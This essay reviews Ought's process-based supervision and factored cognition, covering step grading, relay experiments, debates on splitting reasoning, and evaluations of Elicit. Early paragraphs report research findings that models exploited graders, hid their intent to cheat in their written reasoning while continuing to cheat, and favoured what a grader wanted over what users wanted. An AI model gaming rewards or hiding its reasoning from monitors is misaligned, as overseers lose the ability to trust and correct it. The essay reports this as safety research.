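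DeepSeek had tried step grading and reported that it was unsuccessful. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, and models learned to exploit the grader. This is evidence against learned step graders as a main training signal, but DeepSeek tested neither composition nor MONA. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise describes how models trained directly on such graders can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with automatic checks based on the type of result each operation should return. A program can apply these checks reliably, but a bad step can still return the right type of result.

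Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found a more worrying effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. This result also applies to step grading, because the penalty was based on what the model wrote. The researchers advised developers against putting strong training pressure directly on written reasoning. Composition would avoid this problem only if people could check the work done by each part without relying on that part's own account of it.

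Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the premise behind Ought's safety argument in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model that writes code in the style its grader prefers may be chasing reward, or may have inferred that users want that style too. To tell which, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and trained them on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. The result supports Ought's worry about training on a score, but doesn't show that any of the three methods would solve the problem. Step grading and MONA also have a judge whom a model could learn to please.

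### Whether developers would hold back

Ought expected developers to face strong pressure to abandon the safer design. A team might divide a system into sensible parts, measure the overall result, and then adjust all the parts together to improve it. The measured result almost always gets better, but the parts gradually stop doing the jobs they were built for. This is why Ought called outcome-based training an attractor.

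Ought hoped process-based systems could be an attractor too. One part of such a system might suggest changing some weights because this improves overall results, and another part would evaluate the suggestion and reject it, because every component must keep a role that makes sense by itself. Ought admitted that this protects only individual systems, and only if there is a fairly clear line between parts with such a role and parts without one.

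A commenter, Ivan, asked why the people running the system would include that rule, since they too would be under pressure to improve the final result. Ivan thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost. A company building a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network, and many other products could share the expense of training them. This is a better reason for a business to keep its parts separate, but it applies only where separation saves money, and a shared network can still be as large and opaque as any other.

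Ivan's doubt has historical support. Ought acknowledged that image recognition and language processing both began with structured systems, which end-to-end training replaced. It still considered process-based systems ahead in 2022, because most software used little machine learning, and it hoped that impressive results or laws on algorithmic transparency would strengthen their position. A year later, Lightman and colleagues produced such a result, but DeepSeek's later success with final-answer rewards was evidence for outcome-based training. Ought's fallback was that early accidents would convince people to switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided someone had already made those systems good enough.

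### Lifland's 0.003%

Lifland, the former Ought employee who liked the idea of using AI to speed up alignment research, was much less hopeful about process-based systems. In 2022 he gave rough probabilities for three conditions, each assuming that the ones before it hold:

- Process-based systems can compete with end-to-end training for building AGI: 10%.
- They are also so much better aligned, at equal capability, that they make the difference between catastrophe and safety: 3%.
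- Ought builds AGI or strongly influences the organisation that does: 1%.

Multiplying them gives

0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003,

or 0.003%, about one chance in 33,000. Lifland called the numbers off the cuff. He added that even so small a chance might justify the work, and put its value at $17 million to $167 million on the assumption that the existential risk from AI is 50%.

The multiplication is sound because each probability is conditional on the earlier ones. But the result depends heavily on requiring all three conditions and on guesses that nobody can check. Tripling each guess would still leave them all at 30% or below, but would raise the product 27-fold to 0.08%.

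The last condition is about Ought's influence, not the merits of its idea. Without it, Lifland's estimates imply a 0.3% chance that process-based systems are both competitive and decisive, whoever builds them. Ought had some influence, since the DeepMind and OpenAI teams behind the two maths studies both cited its post. But those teams studied grading a single model's reasoning, and a citation is far from strong influence over how a company builds AGI.

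The first two conditions also exclude partial success. Ought thought the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based when AI became transformative, even if some outcome-based training remained. A method that made certain high-stakes systems easier to check, but never became a competitive way to build AGI, would not count toward Lifland's estimate. His estimate is therefore a reasonable challenge to the hope that Ought's approach would determine how AGI turns out, but it is little help in judging smaller benefits. Those still depend on whether people can divide difficult reasoning into parts small enough to check.

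## Splitting reasoning into small steps

Ought's *Factored Cognition* approaches this question through a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer many questions, but probably not one about a field of physics they have never heard of. Suppose they can hand out 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Together they do about 25 hours of work. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the group grows to

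1 + 100 + 100² = 10,101 people,

who do about 2,500 hours of work. That is more than a full-time year, although nobody spends more than 15 minutes on it.

It is unclear whether this group could achieve what one person achieves in a year. Factored cognition is the bet that an approach like this works for many hard problems.

Ought's training plans depended on that bet. A model can learn to think from examples only if someone records them, and the only concrete way Ought knew to do this was to have people deliberate in many small, explicit actions. A model could imitate those actions, and a system could then apply the model repeatedly to larger problems. Christiano's alignment proposal, *iterated distillation and amplification*, builds on the same idea. Copies of a model work together on a problem too hard for one copy, a new model learns to imitate the group, and the cycle repeats. If important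 problems don't split into small tasks, developers have no small steps for a model to imitate or for people to supervise, and can only train on results.

### From a medical trial down to a paragraph

In its August 2022 question session, Ought gave an example of what a small task looks like. A researcher wants to know whether a trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. Slightly reworded, the question divides as follows:

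- Was the trial double-blind?
  - Were the participants blinded?
    - Did the trial use a placebo?
      - Which paragraphs mention placebos?
      - Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?
    - Could participants tell whether they were getting it?
  - Were the researchers blinded?

In the smallest steps, a model receives one paragraph and one question. It returns a confidence level and the phrases that support its answer. A person can check this in seconds without knowing what "double-blind" means.

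The levels above are harder because someone has to know that placebos matter for blinding and that participants may guess their group from the side effects. If one paragraph mentions a placebo and another implies that everyone knew their treatment, someone also has to decide which paragraph to believe.

### A judge and two experts

Factored evaluation splits the work of judging an answer into smaller steps, rather than the work of producing one. In the version Christiano described in 2019, a judge faces a question too difficult for them, such as one about a long article when they may read only a few hundred characters of it. An honest expert gives a good answer and a malicious expert gives a bad one. The judge chooses between the answers by asking smaller questions, such as what the article's author believes about some point.

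The experts also answer these smaller questions, and the malicious expert can lie again. The experimenters then repeat the contest for a smaller question to see whether a judge would reject the lie. The malicious expert wins if a judge accepts a false answer at a lower level and that answer leads the top-level judge to choose wrongly.

The artificial reading limit simulates a future in which experts, possibly AI systems, know things they couldn't explain to any one judge in a reasonable time. Christiano wanted these contests to work well at scale before AI was powerful enough to take part in them.

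### Experiments with people

Between September and November 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each problem would have taken one of the programmers 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

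Ought concluded that the relay was probably less efficient than one person working alone, but it made no rigorous comparison. The 48 hours averaged 72 minutes per problem, or about seven turns, so many problems got little more time than a single programmer might have needed. But the longest chain, which had 41 players, still failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that no player found in their ten minutes.

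One player recalled opening a ten-page document and needing a whole turn to read it. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said he couldn't conclude much about factored cognition, since the problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault.

Ought published a closer test in January 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges' combined estimates were high enough at every step.

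The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. For the table, the researchers chose the settings for combining judgements after seeing the results, to accept few false claims.

| What the argument contained | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

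Judges who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. This shows that people can sometimes catch a bad argument without seeing all of it. But accuracy on the same arguments fell to as low as 55% under other settings, and the data couldn't show whether adding smaller claims was better than using quotations alone. Ought called the method brittle, mainly because judges disagreed so much about the same step.

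Some of the errors came from splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations described "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review made it clear that the characters were older, but no short quotation did. If S is the claim, q the quotations and t the full text, then in cases like this

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

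A judge can therefore reason well from the quotations and still be wrong. Ought hoped that larger arguments and rebuttals in the critic's own words would fix this, but it had already turned to forecasting. In 2022, Ought said it had been hard to tell whether an experiment had failed because of the method or because of the chosen task.

### The argument from bureaucracy

In a deliberately one-sided 2022 post, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that nobody should have needed such experiments, because anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that people divide cognitive work badly. For example, a business owner knows what a contract is for, and a lawyer knows how to write one. Wentworth expected them to produce a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would alone. Companies would profit from solving this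 problem, yet they have found no general solution.

He accepted that production lines and competitive markets split work well, but argued that an alignment strategy based on splitting has to work for nearly every part of a problem, because one part that can't be divided may ruin the whole. A commenter with experience in engineering teams agreed, saying that ten people can design something better than one person, but only because they constantly explain things to each other. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, which a specialist who sees only the laser won't find.

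Wentworth considered the relay a predictable failure. He remembered turns of about five minutes, though he wasn't sure, and Ought reported ten. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that one person would eventually ignore them and solve the problem alone. Ought's write-up is less bleak and describes one problem where players quickly built on each other's work and found the answer.

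The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that people in companies have different interests, while copies of one person or model would share theirs. He added that companies have to economise on staff, but copies are cheap. Wentworth answered that start-ups where he had worked, with about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also worried that a persuasive but false message from deep inside a large group could spread upwards, because well-meaning people pass on what convinces them. Dai was sceptical of this kind of scheme too, but thought Wentworth was too confident that evidence about companies applied to it.

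Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, added that a company has to teach its working methods to every employee. He said that if every worker is a copy of one model, developers can design an elaborate protocol once and use it everywhere. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depended on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. He was less impressed by Shah's argument that repeated rounds of amplification could imitate groups far larger than any human organisation, because the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse with size.

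Before the relay, Shah predicted that ten-minute turns would be nearly hopeless for one of the harder problems, but he was still fairly optimistic about splitting work between AI systems. The relay's poor results don't show whether he or Wentworth is right, because both expected them. The start-ups are better evidence, since they remove much of the conflict of interest, but they don't test identical workers with a carefully prepared protocol, a test that language models make possible.

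### What splitting did for language models

EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, tried splitting two kinds of arithmetic problems into steps with GPT-3. The first kind was nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. GPT-3 either gave the result directly or first wrote out each step, starting from the innermost brackets. The second kind used functions defined in terms of simpler functions, so each value depended on several others. For these, GPT-3 worked out which values it needed and then combined them, using separate requests.

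| Depth | Nested, direct | Nested, with steps | Functions, direct | Functions, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The better-known results, for nested expressions, come from one model that could see the whole problem and all its earlier steps. The test with functions is closer to factored cognition, but its results are much weaker. In both tests, splitting the problem into steps beat answering directly at every depth. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit, because padding the nested problems with blank space, which gave the model more computation, made direct answers slightly worse.

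Errors compound as problems get deeper because every step has to be right. Suppose each question splits into two smaller ones, errors are independent, and GPT-3 gets each step right 90% of the time (an invented figure). One level of splitting gives three questions and a 73% chance that every answer is right. Two levels give seven questions and a 48% chance, and three levels give 15 questions and a 21% chance. The steps can also get harder to carry out. GPT-3's written solutions to nested problems were malformed (for instance, with unbalanced brackets) 4.5% of the time at depth 1 and 46% of the time at depth 3.

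EleutherAI also tried word problems. GPT-3 scored about 22% when given worked examples, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The examples skipped the difficult part, working out from the text what to calculate. Current models handle such problems easily, but splitting a problem into steps still helps only if someone can find the right steps and the workers can do them.

Ought's most developed test used real research papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, began with a simple program that found the most relevant paragraph and had a language model answer using it. They compared its answers with known correct ones, checked the records of each failure to find the step that went wrong, and improved that step or split it further. The table shows accuracy on papers they had held back for testing.

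| Task | Simple program | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? (48 trials) | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? (20 trials) | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? (135 trial groups) | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains, though the improvement in describing placebos amounts to eight more correct answers. For the placebo question, Reppert and colleagues designed a breakdown that mirrored their own reasoning, with steps for listing the groups in the trial, checking whether one of them had received a placebo, and checking whether participants could have known. These steps contributed almost nothing, and nearly all the improvement came from asking about every paragraph separately and combining the answers. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" did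 nearly as well, at 94%, although it described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

Most of the breakdowns helped because the model used at the time struggled with long texts. Putting as much of the paper as possible into one request scored 69% on the placebo question, slightly worse than the simple program. This reason for splitting weakens as models get better at reading whole papers, but short steps remain easier for people to check.

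The researchers could also tell which step to repair because they knew what the final answer should be. The right answer to a forecast for 2050 isn't known yet, so someone would have to recognise a bad step by examining the step itself. The film-review judges often disagreed about whether a step was bad.

### How Elicit divides its work

In 2022, Elicit's literature review combined about ten subtasks, such as finding papers, ranking them and extracting their claims. Engineers specified which tasks depended on others, and the software ran independent ones in parallel. Further training on human examples had reduced misrepresentations of papers to about 10%, which Ought still considered unacceptable.

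Engineers designed that breakdown in advance, but a model now writes many such breakdowns. Elicit (2025) introduced an agent that turns a user's request into a program and runs it. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 that the agent writes this program in a small language Elicit designed for the purpose, with commands that call other agents to screen papers or extract data. Byun said the system could then process the last of 10,000 documents by the same procedure as the first.

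As an example of why this matters, Stuhlmüller said his team had asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked how many papers had been analysed, general-purpose models replied that they hadn't analysed them all. He called the experiment anecdotal. A program that calls an agent once per paper makes this failure less likely but can't guarantee that the agent reads each paper well. The agents are also built on large models trained on outcomes, so Elicit now supervises the process one level above the models, whereas Ought had wanted the parts themselves to be small and easy to understand. Stuhlmüller considers it "still open" whether checking outputs or checking the process will work better.

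Literature reviews suit this approach because reviewers can judge most papers separately. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, compared Elicit with published Cochrane reviews in November 2026. The authors work for Pfizer and Elicit, so this isn't an independent test. On average, Elicit's search found 95.0% of the studies that a review had included. Its screening kept 96.9% of relevant papers when it read abstracts and 99.5% when it read full texts. Each figure comes from a different sample, but if they all applied to one review and the errors were independent, the share of relevant studies left at the end would be

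0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995 ≈ 0.916.

Three accurate steps would together lose about one relevant study in twelve. Users can reduce the loss by adding keyword searches to Elicit's own search.

Mistakes can also begin with the instructions. In an earlier evaluation against 58 published reviews, Elicit wrongly screened out 6.4% of relevant papers, about half of them because it had generated poor criteria for what to include. Visible steps help here because people can read and correct the criteria before screening starts.

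Outside tests of Elicit's data extraction have had mixed results. *Evaluating the AI Tool Elicit as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (2025) compares Elicit with human reviewers on 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and the reviewers 86.7%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show the two are equally good. In another comparison, on 20 randomised trials, only 4.3% of Elicit's entries deviated from what people had extracted. But for the effects of the treatments, 95% matched only partly, and the researchers advised having a person check the results. Elicit reports that VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm, found nine errors among 1,511 extractions. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on what users ask for and how strictly they mark the answers.

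These tests measure whether Elicit is accurate, but not whether dividing the work is the reason. Testing that would require giving the same model the same papers and computing budget, with and without the division. A team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, came somewhat closer in 2024 when it compared Elicit with GPT-4 Turbo. The team tried GPT-4 Turbo with a single request and with several, and Elicit gave consistently better answers about fisheries papers. However, Elicit differed from the team's set-ups in more than how it split the task.

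The same problem affects Elicit's evidence on harder reasoning. In Elicit's benchmark of high-stakes drug development decisions, its agent identified 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 Max. Elicit's agent also has built-in guidance on reasoning, so the eight-point lead can't be credited to splitting alone. The benchmark also scores only the advice and doesn't track what happened to the drugs, so it can't show whether the decisions were good.
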